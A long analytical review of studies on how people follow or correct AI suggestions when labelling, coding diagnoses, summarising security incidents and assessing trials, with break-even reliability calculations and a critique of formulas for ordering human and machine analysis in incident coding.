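When a task has no accepted reference coding, a suggestion can change the record and nobody can show that it was wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied such a task. They recruited 410 people through an online work platform to label excerpts from community conversations, using a codebook that defined each theme. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and Covid vaccination, and 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

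Each participant worked under one of four conditions. Some labelled the excerpts without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels in a line headed "Suggested tags", and a third group saw the same line with "from AI" added. The rest used a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 excerpts from a Boston project that had its own codebook.

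The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels in the New York set that people also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Agreement required | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% of its labels receiving at least three votes. People found GPT-4's suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. The narrow range in the first row suggests that telling them also did little to stop them from following the suggestions.

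The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motivations for vaccination, with four excerpts. With GPT-4's text suggestions, it had 19 excerpts and was level with "getting back to normal". In an incident database, a shift of this size could lead a safety programme to focus on a minor contributing factor.

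People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. With the suggestions, they also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They got about 12% of the basic comprehension questions wrong, with no significant difference between conditions, so they were apparently still paying attention and could understand a task yet adopt the model's interpretation of it.

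Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the labels. GPT-4's output had an average F1 of 47 out of 100 against the unaided labels, and the same output scored 79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. Llama's score rose from 44 to 79. For the label "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 20 to 76. A safety team would overestimate a coding tool's accuracy in the same way if it tested the tool against codes that its analysts had accepted from it. The team would also find that its analysts agreed with one another more than before, simply because they had all seen the same suggestions.

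The suggestions may have improved the labels. Untrained people often disagreed on this task, and with 20 labels to consider, they may have overlooked some that GPT-4 pointed out. Some of the 15 additional excerpts labelled as being about basing decisions on data may have been labelled correctly. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so the two models may have applied the categories differently from people, not just more thoroughly. Only careful independent coding could settle which labels were better, and even then experts might disagree.

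Of the experiments here, Schroeder and colleagues' has the task most similar to causal coding, with short narratives, a long codebook and several defensible answers. The main difference is that the participants were crowdworkers, who have no special knowledge of the subject and no responsibility for what happens to the labels. The mammography and pathology results suggest that experienced analysts would follow suggestions less readily, but don't suggest that they would be immune. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would depart from the suggestions more often.

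### How reliable suggestions need to be

Suggestions can cause errors and still be worth having, if the correct ones help enough. Let a_c be a person's accuracy after a correct suggestion, a_w their accuracy after a wrong one and u their accuracy without suggestions. If a share p of the suggestions is correct, the person's average accuracy with the tool is

p × a_c + (1 − p) × a_w

The tool helps if this is greater than u. Provided that people do better after correct suggestions than after wrong ones, rearranging gives the break-even reliability:

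p > (u − a_w) ÷ (a_c − a_w)

The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 0.797 when the suggestion was correct (a_c) and 0.198 when it was wrong (a_w). Their unaided accuracy is unknown, but if it were 0.65, the break-even reliability would be (0.65 − 0.198) ÷ (0.797 − 0.198), or about 0.75. In the test set, only 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, a reliability of 0.70. At that reliability, the radiologists' average accuracy is about 0.62, three percentage points below the assumed unaided accuracy.

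The result is sensitive to the assumption. The next table gives the break-even reliability for each group at three assumed levels of unaided accuracy.

| Radiologists | Unaided accuracy 55% | Unaided accuracy 65% | Unaided accuracy 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 59% | 75% | 92% |
| Moderately experienced | 53% | 71% | 89% |
| Very experienced | 26% | 53% | 80% |

Someone who accepts every suggestion is as accurate as the tool, so the tool helps only if it is more accurate than that person working alone. Someone who always recognises a wrong suggestion, and then does as well as they would have unaided, loses nothing from it, so even a tool that is only occasionally right is useful to them. Most people fall between these extremes. The very experienced radiologists have a lower threshold than the others in each column because they resisted more of the wrong suggestions, but they would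 probably also have been more accurate alone, which moves them to the right in the table.

In causal coding, reliability has to be measured separately for each kind of code. Liu's tool, for example, had a precision of 91% for skill-based errors but only 21% for mental awareness. The 75% threshold comes from mammograms and an assumed unaided accuracy, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same threshold for analysts. If it did apply, they would benefit from suggestions of skill-based errors and do better without suggestions of mental awareness. A safety team could estimate its own threshold by having analysts code comparable sets of reports with and without suggestions, then comparing the results with a reference coding that the tool had not influenced. The calculation would not help with reports that two experts would code differently.

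The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If analysts make different mistakes when working alone, some will cancel out in the statistics. If a tool repeatedly codes understaffing as carelessness, it pushes the totals in one direction, so the statistics could get worse even if the average accuracy of individual codes stayed the same. Errors also differ in the harm they do. Coding an honest lapse as a violation could get a mechanic fired, while confusing two kinds of fatigue probably would not.

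Unaided accuracy may change once people get used to a tool. *Augmentation or erosion* reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures during the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The endoscopists may have lost skill, but a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If analysts lost skill in this way, u and the break-even reliability would both fall, and the tool would appear more valuable because its users had become worse at working without it.

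### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

A more reliable tool may make its users worse at catching the errors that remain, whether through complacency or for other reasons. This is an inference from how people might reasonably behave, because the experiments described above did not compare how well people detected errors at different error rates.

Suppose a tool proposes "skill-based error" for the loose fasteners, and the analyst notices the mechanic's remark that most of the night crew tick the card at the end. Suppose also that warning signs like this are eight times as common with wrong suggestions as with correct ones. If 30% of the tool's suggestions are wrong, the probability that this one is wrong is 77%, by Bayes' rule:

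(0.30 × 8) ÷ (0.30 × 8 + 0.70) ≈ 0.77

If only 5% of a tool's suggestions are wrong, the same sign means a suggestion has about a 30% chance of being wrong. An analyst who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the suggestion from the first tool and accept it from the second. Her reasoning would be correct in both cases, but she would miss more of the second tool's errors.

She could instead look for more evidence, but that also finds fewer errors for the time it takes. If a check takes ten minutes and always reveals an error when there is one, she will spend an average of 33 minutes per error found with the first tool and 200 minutes with the second. A manager who sees twenty checks produce one correction may decide the time would be better spent on the backlog.

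Analysts get less practice at recognising errors when errors are rare. The remaining errors may also be subtler, because the obvious ones are easiest for developers to remove.

None of this means that a less reliable tool would be safer. What matters for the database is how many wrong suggestions get through:

number of suggestions × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

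Halving a tool's errors can increase the number that get through, but only if reviewers were catching more than half of them before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 30 get through. If an improved tool makes 50 errors but reviewers catch only 30% of them, 35 get through. If they catch half of the 50, 25 get through. All three groups of radiologists gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. For reviewers like them, halving the errors would reduce the number that get through even if they stopped checking altogether.

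Experiment participants who see errors in 30% or 50% of cases have many chances to become suspicious. People using a better tool in everyday work would see far fewer wrong suggestions, but they might follow a larger share of them than the experiments indicate.

### A trial that found no copying

A large trial in ordinary hospital practice seems to contradict these results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients on a phone before they see a specialist. PreA then writes a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and treatment, and preliminary diagnoses. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the patients used PreA, some with help from staff. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.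 Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They took 576 clinical notes about patients who had used PreA and 300 about patients who had not, and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, to tell them apart. On notes it had not seen, the classifier did little better than chance, with an F1 of 57 out of 100. The researchers also compared the notes' histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments separately, and found no significant differences. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the specialists did not adopt the LLM's content directly.

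The trial provides evidence against wholesale copying, but its design made copying difficult. Specialists read the reports on the patients' phones because the researchers wanted to prevent them from copying text into their notes. The classifier might also miss subtler influence, such as a wrong diagnosis that a specialist took from the report and wrote down in a few words of their own. The same specialists also saw patients from every group, so if PreA changed their general habits, the change could appear in all of the notes.

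The specialists seem to have used the suggestions. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. When experts compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, they found substantial agreement on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and disagreement in only 2.8% to 5.7% across history, diagnosis and tests. The remaining quarter to a third could not be compared because the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. The reports and notes would agree closely if the reports were accurate, but also if the specialists followed them. To tell which happened, the researchers would have had to look at cases in which PreA was wrong, and they did not plant any errors.

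The most relevant difference for an incident team is that PreA's specialists had the patient in front of them. They could ask another question or examine the patient before accepting a diagnosis, so they had evidence that did not depend on the chatbot. An incident analyst is in a similar position only if they can go beyond the narrative, for example by phoning the mechanic. A coding tool that enters the suggested code when the analyst clicks "accept" also lacks PreA's barrier to copying. A team could add one by showing suggestions away from the form and having analysts enter each code themselves. This would prevent accidental acceptance, but an analyst who believes a wrong suggestion could still type it in.

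## How analysts and coders use suggestions in their work

In everyday work, the errors in a tool's suggestions are real rather than planted, and other people rely on the final record. Studies of analysts and coders have mostly measured how much people edit the suggestions, how long they take and whether they like the tool, and few have checked whether the final record is correct.

### Security analysts at Google

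When a security team closes an investigation, an analyst writes a short summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM could write these summaries at Google, or help analysts write them. Eighteen Google security analysts took part, most with at least ten years' experience. The study used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing.

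For each incident, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, received the investigation ticket without its final summary. The ticket contained the investigators' running comments and their tags for suspected causes, such as "weak password". The model therefore mostly had to condense causes that an analyst had already identified.

In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the tickets and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the colleague's in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They mentioned factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%, but criticised the facts in the human summary in only 4%. In 41% of comparisons, however, they credited the model's summary with relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

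Some of the errors concerned causes and would look normal in an incident report. One of the model's summaries included a guess about how a key had leaked. Another implied that security software had blocked malware before it could run, although the first stage had run. A third included a claim, absent from the ticket, that the project's owner was "working to improve security measures".

The 42% figure is a share of comparisons, not of summaries. Each of the model's 50 summaries appeared in about four comparisons, so an error that one analyst noticed and three missed would count in only one of the four. The share of summaries containing an error could therefore be well above 42%. Kramer and colleagues do not report how often one analyst missed an error that another caught, although they could have measured this from the repeated readings.

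In the second experiment, 15 analysts wrote 67 summaries from a blank page and edited 75 of the model's drafts, all for incidents they had not seen in the first experiment. They changed a median of 27% of a draft, or 85 characters, and changed a quarter of the drafts by less than 1%. They reported making at least minor factual corrections to 59% of the drafts. Sometimes they deleted the draft and started again.

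Editing barely changed the length of the drafts, which had a median of 349 characters before and 345 after, compared with 264 for summaries that people wrote alone. The analysts apparently kept much of the model's structure and selection of details, even when they corrected individual statements. In an incident database, a draft could similarly determine which factors the record covers, while the expert focuses on how it describes them.

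Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 to write from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). They probably spent much of that time reading the ticket, which they had to do in either case. At work, they would be summarising an investigation they had just finished. People who code incident reports often read about events that someone else investigated, so in this respect the experiment is more like incident coding than normal practice at Google.

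Analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Of the thirteen who also answered a survey about the overall experience, seven preferred to work from drafts and five preferred to write alone. They split evenly on which produced better summaries. They complained most about the effort of checking facts. One analyst said that when the model made things up, checking and correcting the draft took longer than writing a new one.

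Another analyst valued writing because it forced them to step back and check that they had followed every line of investigation and that everything added up. Someone who edits a finished draft may skip this check, and neither editing time nor the amount of changed text would show that they had.

### Preferred summaries and remaining errors

Kramer and colleagues then asked two other analysts to compare the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. The analysts preferred the edited drafts in 77% of the 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

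This is weaker evidence for the tool than it seems. Analysts wrote the originals during their normal work, possibly in a hurry, whereas the people editing drafts were in a study and had a list of what a good summary contains. The 67 summaries written from scratch in the same experiment would have been a fairer comparison, but the two raters did not assess them. The edited drafts were also about 30% longer, and the raters may have preferred them for the extra detail.

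Preferences don't show how many factual errors remained in the edited drafts, and nobody checked those drafts against the tickets, so the error-detection rate is unknown. Analysts corrected facts in 59% of the drafts. If another 10% contained an error that nobody noticed, analysts caught errors in 86% of the faulty drafts (59 ÷ 69). If another 30% did, the figure falls to 66% (59 ÷ 89). The published results are compatible with either figure, and both could overstate how many errors analysts caught, because an analyst who corrects one error in a draft can still miss another.

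Some indirect evidence suggests that the analysts checked carefully. Those who edited the drafts corrected facts in 59% of them, whereas those who only compared summaries mentioned factual errors 42% of the time. Having to produce the final text may have made people more attentive, but the comparison group may also have left out minor errors that did not affect their choice. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts could miss some errors.

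### Diagnosis coding with suggestions

Hospital coders do a similar job to incident coders on a much larger scale. They read a patient's discharge summary and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which has more than 60,000 codes in some versions. Hospitals use these codes for billing and statistics. The doctor has usually named the diagnosis in the text, so suggested codes should be more reliable and easier to check than suggested contributing factors.

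Three studies compared coders' work with and without suggestions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, tested a neural network at a hospital in Taiwan. The network predates today's LLMs. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, ran an online trial with Norwegian and Swedish coders, using a tool that suggested five to seven codes per note. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, followed coders at another Taiwanese hospital for 13 weeks of routine work.

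| Study | Coders and records | Time without and with suggestions | Accuracy without and with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8 coders, 60 notes | Median 5 min 39 s and 5 min 43 s | Median F1 of 83.2 and 92.2 |
| Chomutare and colleagues, long notes | 15 coders, 10 notes each | Median 270 s and 121.5 s | 62% and 67% correct |
| Chomutare and colleagues, short notes | The same 15 coders, 10 notes each | Median 101.5 s and 119 s | 60% and 70% correct |
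| Dai and colleagues | 10 coders, 10,688 records | Significantly faster with suggestions | Not compared |

In the 2021 study, suggestions improved accuracy without saving time. The coders with the lowest scores gained the most, with one rising from an F1 of 65.2 to 89.2 and another from 76.6 to 97.8. The best coder's score fell from 98.0 to 95.1, and one other coder lost about two points. Suggestions may be most useful to weaker coders, while the strongest have little to gain and could be misled. But each coder worked on only ten cases without the tool, then five different cases with it. One or two codes could account for the best coder's loss, and a coder who did unusually badly on the first ten cases would probably have improved even without suggestions.

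The coders in that study did not simply accept the tool's output. Their median F1 when using the tool was about 20 points higher than the 71.5 the tool scored in its own tests. Those tests used records from a different hospital, so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that coders with access to the records can do better with the tool than either the tool alone or coders working unaided.

In the Scandinavian trial, Chomutare and colleagues estimated that the tool saved 123 seconds on long notes (95% confidence interval 81 to 164) and found no significant difference in time on short ones. Neither improvement in accuracy was statistically significant. One group of nine coded the long notes alone and the short notes with the tool, and another group of six did the reverse, so each row of the table compares different people. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine coders in the first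 group were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in the second.

The mostly Swedish group was faster on both sets of notes, although it had the tool only for the long ones. If the tool shortens coding by the same proportion for long and short notes, the published medians imply a saving of about 27%, and the remaining difference is due to that group's greater speed. The tool might instead help only with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues conclude. The trial cannot settle this, because note length changed at the same time as which group had the tool.

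Over both sets, the coders matched the reference coding, which came mainly from one senior coder, on 69% of notes with the tool and 61% without it. This difference could be due to chance. On the other 31% of notes coded with the tool, the coders might have chosen a wrong suggestion or passed over a correct one. The software logged whether coders accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but the paper does not report the counts.

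### Thirteen weeks of routine coding

The longest of the three studies is also the most realistic, since the coders in Taiwan were doing their normal jobs. They used three different models in turn and also coded manually. The share of discharge summaries they coded with assistance rose from 37.26% in October 2024 to 79.63% in November and 90.59% in December. Dai and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of growing familiarity and trust, which they credit partly to training and support from managers.

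The adoption figures count every use of the assisted workflow, whether or not the coder accepted its suggestions, so the rise does not show that coders accepted more suggestions. The figures also depend on the schedule, which each week assigned each coder to manual coding or one of the three models. An even rotation among these four options would have produced about 75% assisted coding regardless of what the coders thought of it.

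Coding was faster with all three models (p < 0.001 for each), but here too, the schedule means that some of the time saved could have come from experience or changes in workload. If the monthly workload was steady, about two-thirds of the manual coding took place in October, when the coders had the least practice with the assisted workflow. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week.

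Time saved did not correspond to the quality of the suggestions. In the paper, HAN, an older type of neural network, has an F1 of 22 on records from the trial, compared with 53 for PubMedGPT-2 and 75 to 78 for versions of BioMistral. Yet PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, and even HAN saved some. If these scores reflect the versions that the coders used, a tool whose suggestions were mostly wrong still made them faster. The interface may have helped, or coders may have spent less time looking for codes that the tool had not suggested, which would mean more omission errors.

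Dai and colleagues write that the coders maintained their accuracy, but they report no comparison of accuracy with and without suggestions. The F1 scores cannot show whether accuracy was maintained, because they measure how well the models matched the recorded codes. The coders themselves apparently assigned those codes, many of them with a model's suggestions on the screen. Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment showed how much labels assigned this way can inflate a model's scores.

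The coders gave 1,947 satisfaction ratings during the trial, and BioMistral's were the best. Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than the most senior ones. Dai and colleagues, who had expected the opposite, suggest that experienced coders can use the output to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge it. The finding is tentative because there were only ten coders. An eleventh, close to retirement, withdrew because they did not want to use the assisted interface. New analysts on an incident team might likewise want the most help from a tool and be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

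### Experts who replaced four answers in ten

Researchers who review medical evidence also judge causes from incomplete reports when they assess whether the way a clinical trial was run could have biased its results. In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) built a tool to help with this assessment and recorded what experts did with its output, which the coding studies did not report.

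The experts work through up to 22 standard questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". For each question, the tool finds passages in the trial report, and an LLM proposes an answer and a rationale, which the expert can change. A set of flowcharts then converts the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

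This task resembles causal coding more than diagnosis coding does, because experts often disagree about the answers. When two experts independently assessed 20 reports with the tool, their agreement coefficient was only 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One tended to be stricter when a report left something out. After a meeting, they agreed on every question.

Two experts used the tool on 276 trial reports in early 2024, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They replaced 42.4% of the 4,551 proposed answers and edited 28.7% of the rationales, so they changed the answer but kept the model's rationale for at least 622 questions, or about 14%. Sometimes the rationale would still have fitted, for example if the expert only changed "yes" to "probably yes". In other cases, the record may now contain an argument for an answer that the expert rejected. The same could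 happen in an incident database if an analyst replaced "skill-based error" with "routine violation" but left the explanation about a memory lapse.

After correcting the model's answers, the experts rated 47 of the 276 trials as high risk, whereas the uncorrected answers would have put 101 in that category. The flowcharts can turn a few overcautious answers into a higher risk rating for the whole trial, much as an early HFACS code affects the later ones.

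Chintalapati and colleagues' data allow a rough check for anchoring, which they did not measure. On 245 other reports that experts had assessed without the tool, GPT-3.5's answers had an F1 of 55 or 70, depending on how the scores are averaged. Experts who saw its suggestions kept 57.6% of them, which is within that range. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, seeing the suggestions roughly doubled people's agreement with GPT-4.

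The comparison is imprecise because the reports were different and the F1 scores treat "yes" and "probably yes" as the same answer. But it shows no sign that suggestions influenced the experts as strongly as they influenced the crowdworkers. The experts had graduate training and experience with such reviews, and the tool made so many errors that they had good reason to keep checking its answers. It is unknown whether they would have been as independent with a more accurate model.

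For 356 questions, about 8% of the total, the experts also added a passage from the report that the tool had not selected. They told Chintalapati and colleagues that the tool saved them time on the assessment itself, and that they spent this time finding and judging evidence. Nobody measured these times or tested whether the assessments improved as a result.

### Incident teams in security, cloud services and hospitals

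Some analysts use LLMs without asking for a cause or a code. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, summarises a ten-month field study of 45 security analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The two most common topics were understanding computer commands (31%) and writing and editing text (22%). Many of the interactions were one-off questions, and only some of the analysts kept using the model.

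*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper about deploying an AI assistant in a security operations centre, cites the same field study as evidence that analysts used the model to interpret data but made the decisions themselves. This seems safer than having analysts review an LLM's verdicts, since they have to draw the conclusion, but the model can still influence it. An analyst who asks what a command does and is told that it is routine maintenance is unlikely to record it as part of an attack, so a wrong explanation could lead to a wrong attribution even if the model never proposes one.

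Engineers who keep cloud services running have less time to form their own view during an outage. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a tool that analyses system logs and reports possible root causes to them. The engineers hesitated at first to act on its summaries. According to the developers, they came to use it mainly because they could check the log evidence behind each hypothesis. Even when they trusted the overall conclusion, they consulted this evidence to understand the incident better and decide what to investigate next. The developers base this on feedback they received and give no figures for how often the engineers accepted a diagnosis or how often the diagnoses were right.

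In hospitals, the people who process incident reports may have little time to check suggested codes. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* found that they are often unit managers with several other duties. Some had to compile statistics by hand, or print reports to fill them out, because the software was slow or lacked the necessary functions. A tool that proposed codes would appeal to these managers, but those who adopted it to save time might spend little of that time reviewing its suggestions.

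Tools for this work are still at an early stage. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* describes a system that classifies incidents as nurses report them. Experts and prospective users rated its content as relevant and clear, but its developers say they have not yet established its reliability, usability in practice or clinical effectiveness. The physicists who scored root cause analyses for Wang and colleagues did not have to complete an incident record using those analyses, so their scores do not show what they would have accepted in their normal work.

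None of these studies measured how often incident teams accept a wrong cause, and none of the field studies covers aviation or drug-safety teams. The closest figures come from diagnosis coding and the assessment of clinical trials. The text contains the answer more often in those tasks than in incident analysis, so incident teams could accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate.

Measuring this would require checking the causes themselves, not just how much text reviewers change. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of LLMs on cloud incidents, includes an example in which file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly identified the failing uploads but attributed them to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored well on automatic measures that count words shared with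 the correct answer, because it described the same symptoms in similar phrases. Counting edits has the same weakness, since correcting the cause in that answer would change only a few words, while polishing the style might change a quarter of the text and leave the cause wrong.

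## Who judges first: the order of human and machine analysis

In most of these workplace studies, the model first proposed a code, an answer or a draft, and the expert worked from it. A team can also have the expert form a view before seeing the model's output, or not use the model to identify causes. Which order is better depends on how much a suggestion narrows the expert's own search and how often the suggestion is right.

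### Four ways to divide the work

For the report about the loose fasteners, a team could choose among four arrangements:

- Draft and review: the model reads the narrative and proposes codes, and the analyst accepts, changes or rejects them.
- Separate analysis: the analyst and the model each code the report without seeing the other's codes. The analyst then compares the two lists and settles the differences.
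- Clerical use: the model puts the events in order, spells out abbreviations and fills in fields such as the date and shift. It proposes no causes.
- Expert first: the analyst codes the report, and the model then reads those codes and looks for gaps, such as an HFACS level with nothing in it.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, compares these arrangements mathematically for safety analysis, in which engineers try to list the ways machines such as robots, vehicles and medical devices could fail before they do. The "competence shadow" is the way an AI-generated analysis narrows an engineer's thinking. Siddique considers a plausible but incomplete list especially dangerous, because a reviewer finds nothing in it to correct and may not think of what is missing. In automation bias terms, missing such a gap is an omission error. Draft and review is the arrangement most exposed to these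 errors, and Siddique describes it as the unexamined default in current research and practice.

### The formulas

Siddique proposes four mechanisms by which a draft weakens its reviewer and gives each a value between 0 and 1, where 1 would mean no effect.

| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft defines what seems worth considering, so 80% of the possible failures remain in view | 0.8 |
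| Attention allocation | Checking the draft takes 70% of the effort and leaves 30% for an independent search | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Engineers keep only 70% of their own findings that conflict with the draft | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers allow 40% less time because a draft already exists | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four values gives about 0.10, so a reviewer keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find issues that the draft missed. Let s be this product, h the share of issues that one expert finds alone, m the share that the AI model finds and k the number of experts. For draft and review, the expected share of issues found is

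m + (1 − m) × [1 − (1 − s × h)^k]

Siddique sets h, the share of issues an expert finds without the tool, at 0.85 and m, the share the tool's draft contains, at 0.65. Everything in the draft goes into the final analysis. A single reviewer then finds 8.6% of the issues that the draft missed, which adds three percentage points. The total is 68%, well below the 85% that the same expert would find alone.

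For separate analysis, the formula is

1 − ρ × b − (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − m)

where ρ is the extent to which the experts and the AI model miss the same things, and b is the probability that a shared blind spot hides an issue from all of them. With ρ at 0.3, b at 0.4 and three experts, the result is 88%.

Clerical use has the simplest formula:

h × (1 − ε × δ)

Here ε is the probability that a supposedly clerical task involves a judgement, and δ is the share of issues that such a mistake affects. Siddique sets ε to 0.03 and δ to 0.5, which gives 84%, and assumes a 30% time saving on the clerical work.

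If the expert goes first, the share is

h + (1 − h) × a × (1 − r) × m

where a is the share of the AI model's additional findings that the expert accepts, and r measures how far reading the expert's analysis limits the model's search. With a at 0.7 and r at 0.3, the result is 90%, the highest of the four.

All these parameters are assumptions. Siddique chose values that seemed consistent with research on automation bias, and notes that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique also claims that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but the formulas do not support some of these conclusions.

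### Problems with the comparison

The 88% for separate analysis is for three experts, while the 68% for draft and review is for one. With three reviewers, draft and review reaches about 73%. With one expert, separate analysis falls to about 84%, below the 85% the expert would find without the AI model. The 84% must be too low, because the combined list includes everything the expert found. The combined figure would be about 95% if the expert and the model missed issues independently.

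The shared blind spots seem to cause the discrepancy. With Siddique's values, they hide 12% of all issues from everyone, and the formula then applies the expert's usual 15% miss rate to most of the rest. Such an expert would find at most 77.5% of the issues alone (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.85), so the 85% baseline describes a more capable person. That baseline is also for only one person, while three experts who worked without a tool and missed issues independently would together find 99.7% (1 − 0.15³). The published 88% therefore cannot show that adding a model improves on what three people would find without one.

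Siddique also derives how good a tool must be before draft and review matches one expert working alone:

m ≥ h × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × h)

The paper puts this threshold at 0.74, but its own values give 0.84. At 0.74, draft and review would find about 76% of the issues, nine points below the baseline. A team that relied on the printed figure could adopt a tool that fails the paper's test.

The advantage of going first depends heavily on how much time the expert has. Siddique writes that time pressure also applies to the expert's initial analysis, but the formula leaves it out. If a manager allowed only 60% of the usual time, as in the draft-and-review example, and the expert found proportionally fewer issues, the result would fall from 90% to 67%. Even at 85% of the usual time, it would fall to 81%. An organisation that buys a tool to clear a backlog and cuts analysts' time accordingly should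 not expect the expert-first order to protect the analysis.

For incident coding, the formulas' most serious omission is false findings. They count only the issues found, leave out commission errors, and in draft and review assume that the reviewer checks perfectly and keeps every correct item. In hazard analysis, an unnecessary item may give engineers some extra work. In an incident database, a false contributing factor enters the statistics and may put blame on someone. Suppose a model looking for gaps proposes ten extra factors across a batch of reports, and three are real. An analyst who accepts 70% of them without being able to tell which are real will add about two real factors and five false ones, but Siddique's formula would count only the two real ones.

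Combining lists also works badly when the codes are mutually exclusive. If the analyst codes the loose fasteners as a routine violation and the model codes them as a skill-based error, separate analysis reveals the disagreement, but she still needs further evidence to resolve it.

The prediction that draft and review is worse than working alone depends mainly on s, the share of their own ability that reviewers keep when the draft has missed something. With a tool that finds 65% of the issues, reviewers would have to keep about two-thirds of that ability to match an expert working alone, but Siddique assumes they keep a tenth.

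Two earlier experiments provide a rough check on Siddique's result. When the AI missed a cancer, the British breast-screening readers kept about 55% of their usual sensitivity. In Skitka's experiment, when the automated aid failed to flag an event, aided students responded about 61% as often as unaided students. Putting these ratios into Siddique's formula gives 81% to 83% for draft and review, and adding the assumed 40% cut in time lowers this to about 75%. The direction of Siddique's result is therefore plausible, but the loss is probably much smaller than 17 points unless an organisation also cuts the time allowed. However, this evidence comes from images and gauges, and a persuasive causal explanation might narrow an analyst's search more than a missing mark on a scan does.

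A safety team that compares coding with and without suggestions could also measure s for its own tool by removing some correct suggestions and seeing how often reviewers notice the gaps.

### Making people decide before they see advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had already tested whether delaying advice makes people less likely to follow it when it is wrong. They used cognitive forcing functions, which are interventions that make people think at the moment of decision. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

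The experiment included three forcing designs. In one, participants made their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. A further group worked without AI.

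| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct source, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion about the source | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Even with these designs, people followed almost half of the wrong suggestions and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The results combine the three designs, so they do not isolate the effect of deciding first.

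Overall accuracy barely changed, although people did much better when the AI was wrong. They therefore seem to have rejected some correct suggestions. The published averages imply that accuracy after a correct suggestion fell from roughly 72% to roughly 67%. The AI was right three times out of four, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Forcing people to think first should help more when the tool is less reliable, but could reduce average accuracy when it is very reliable.

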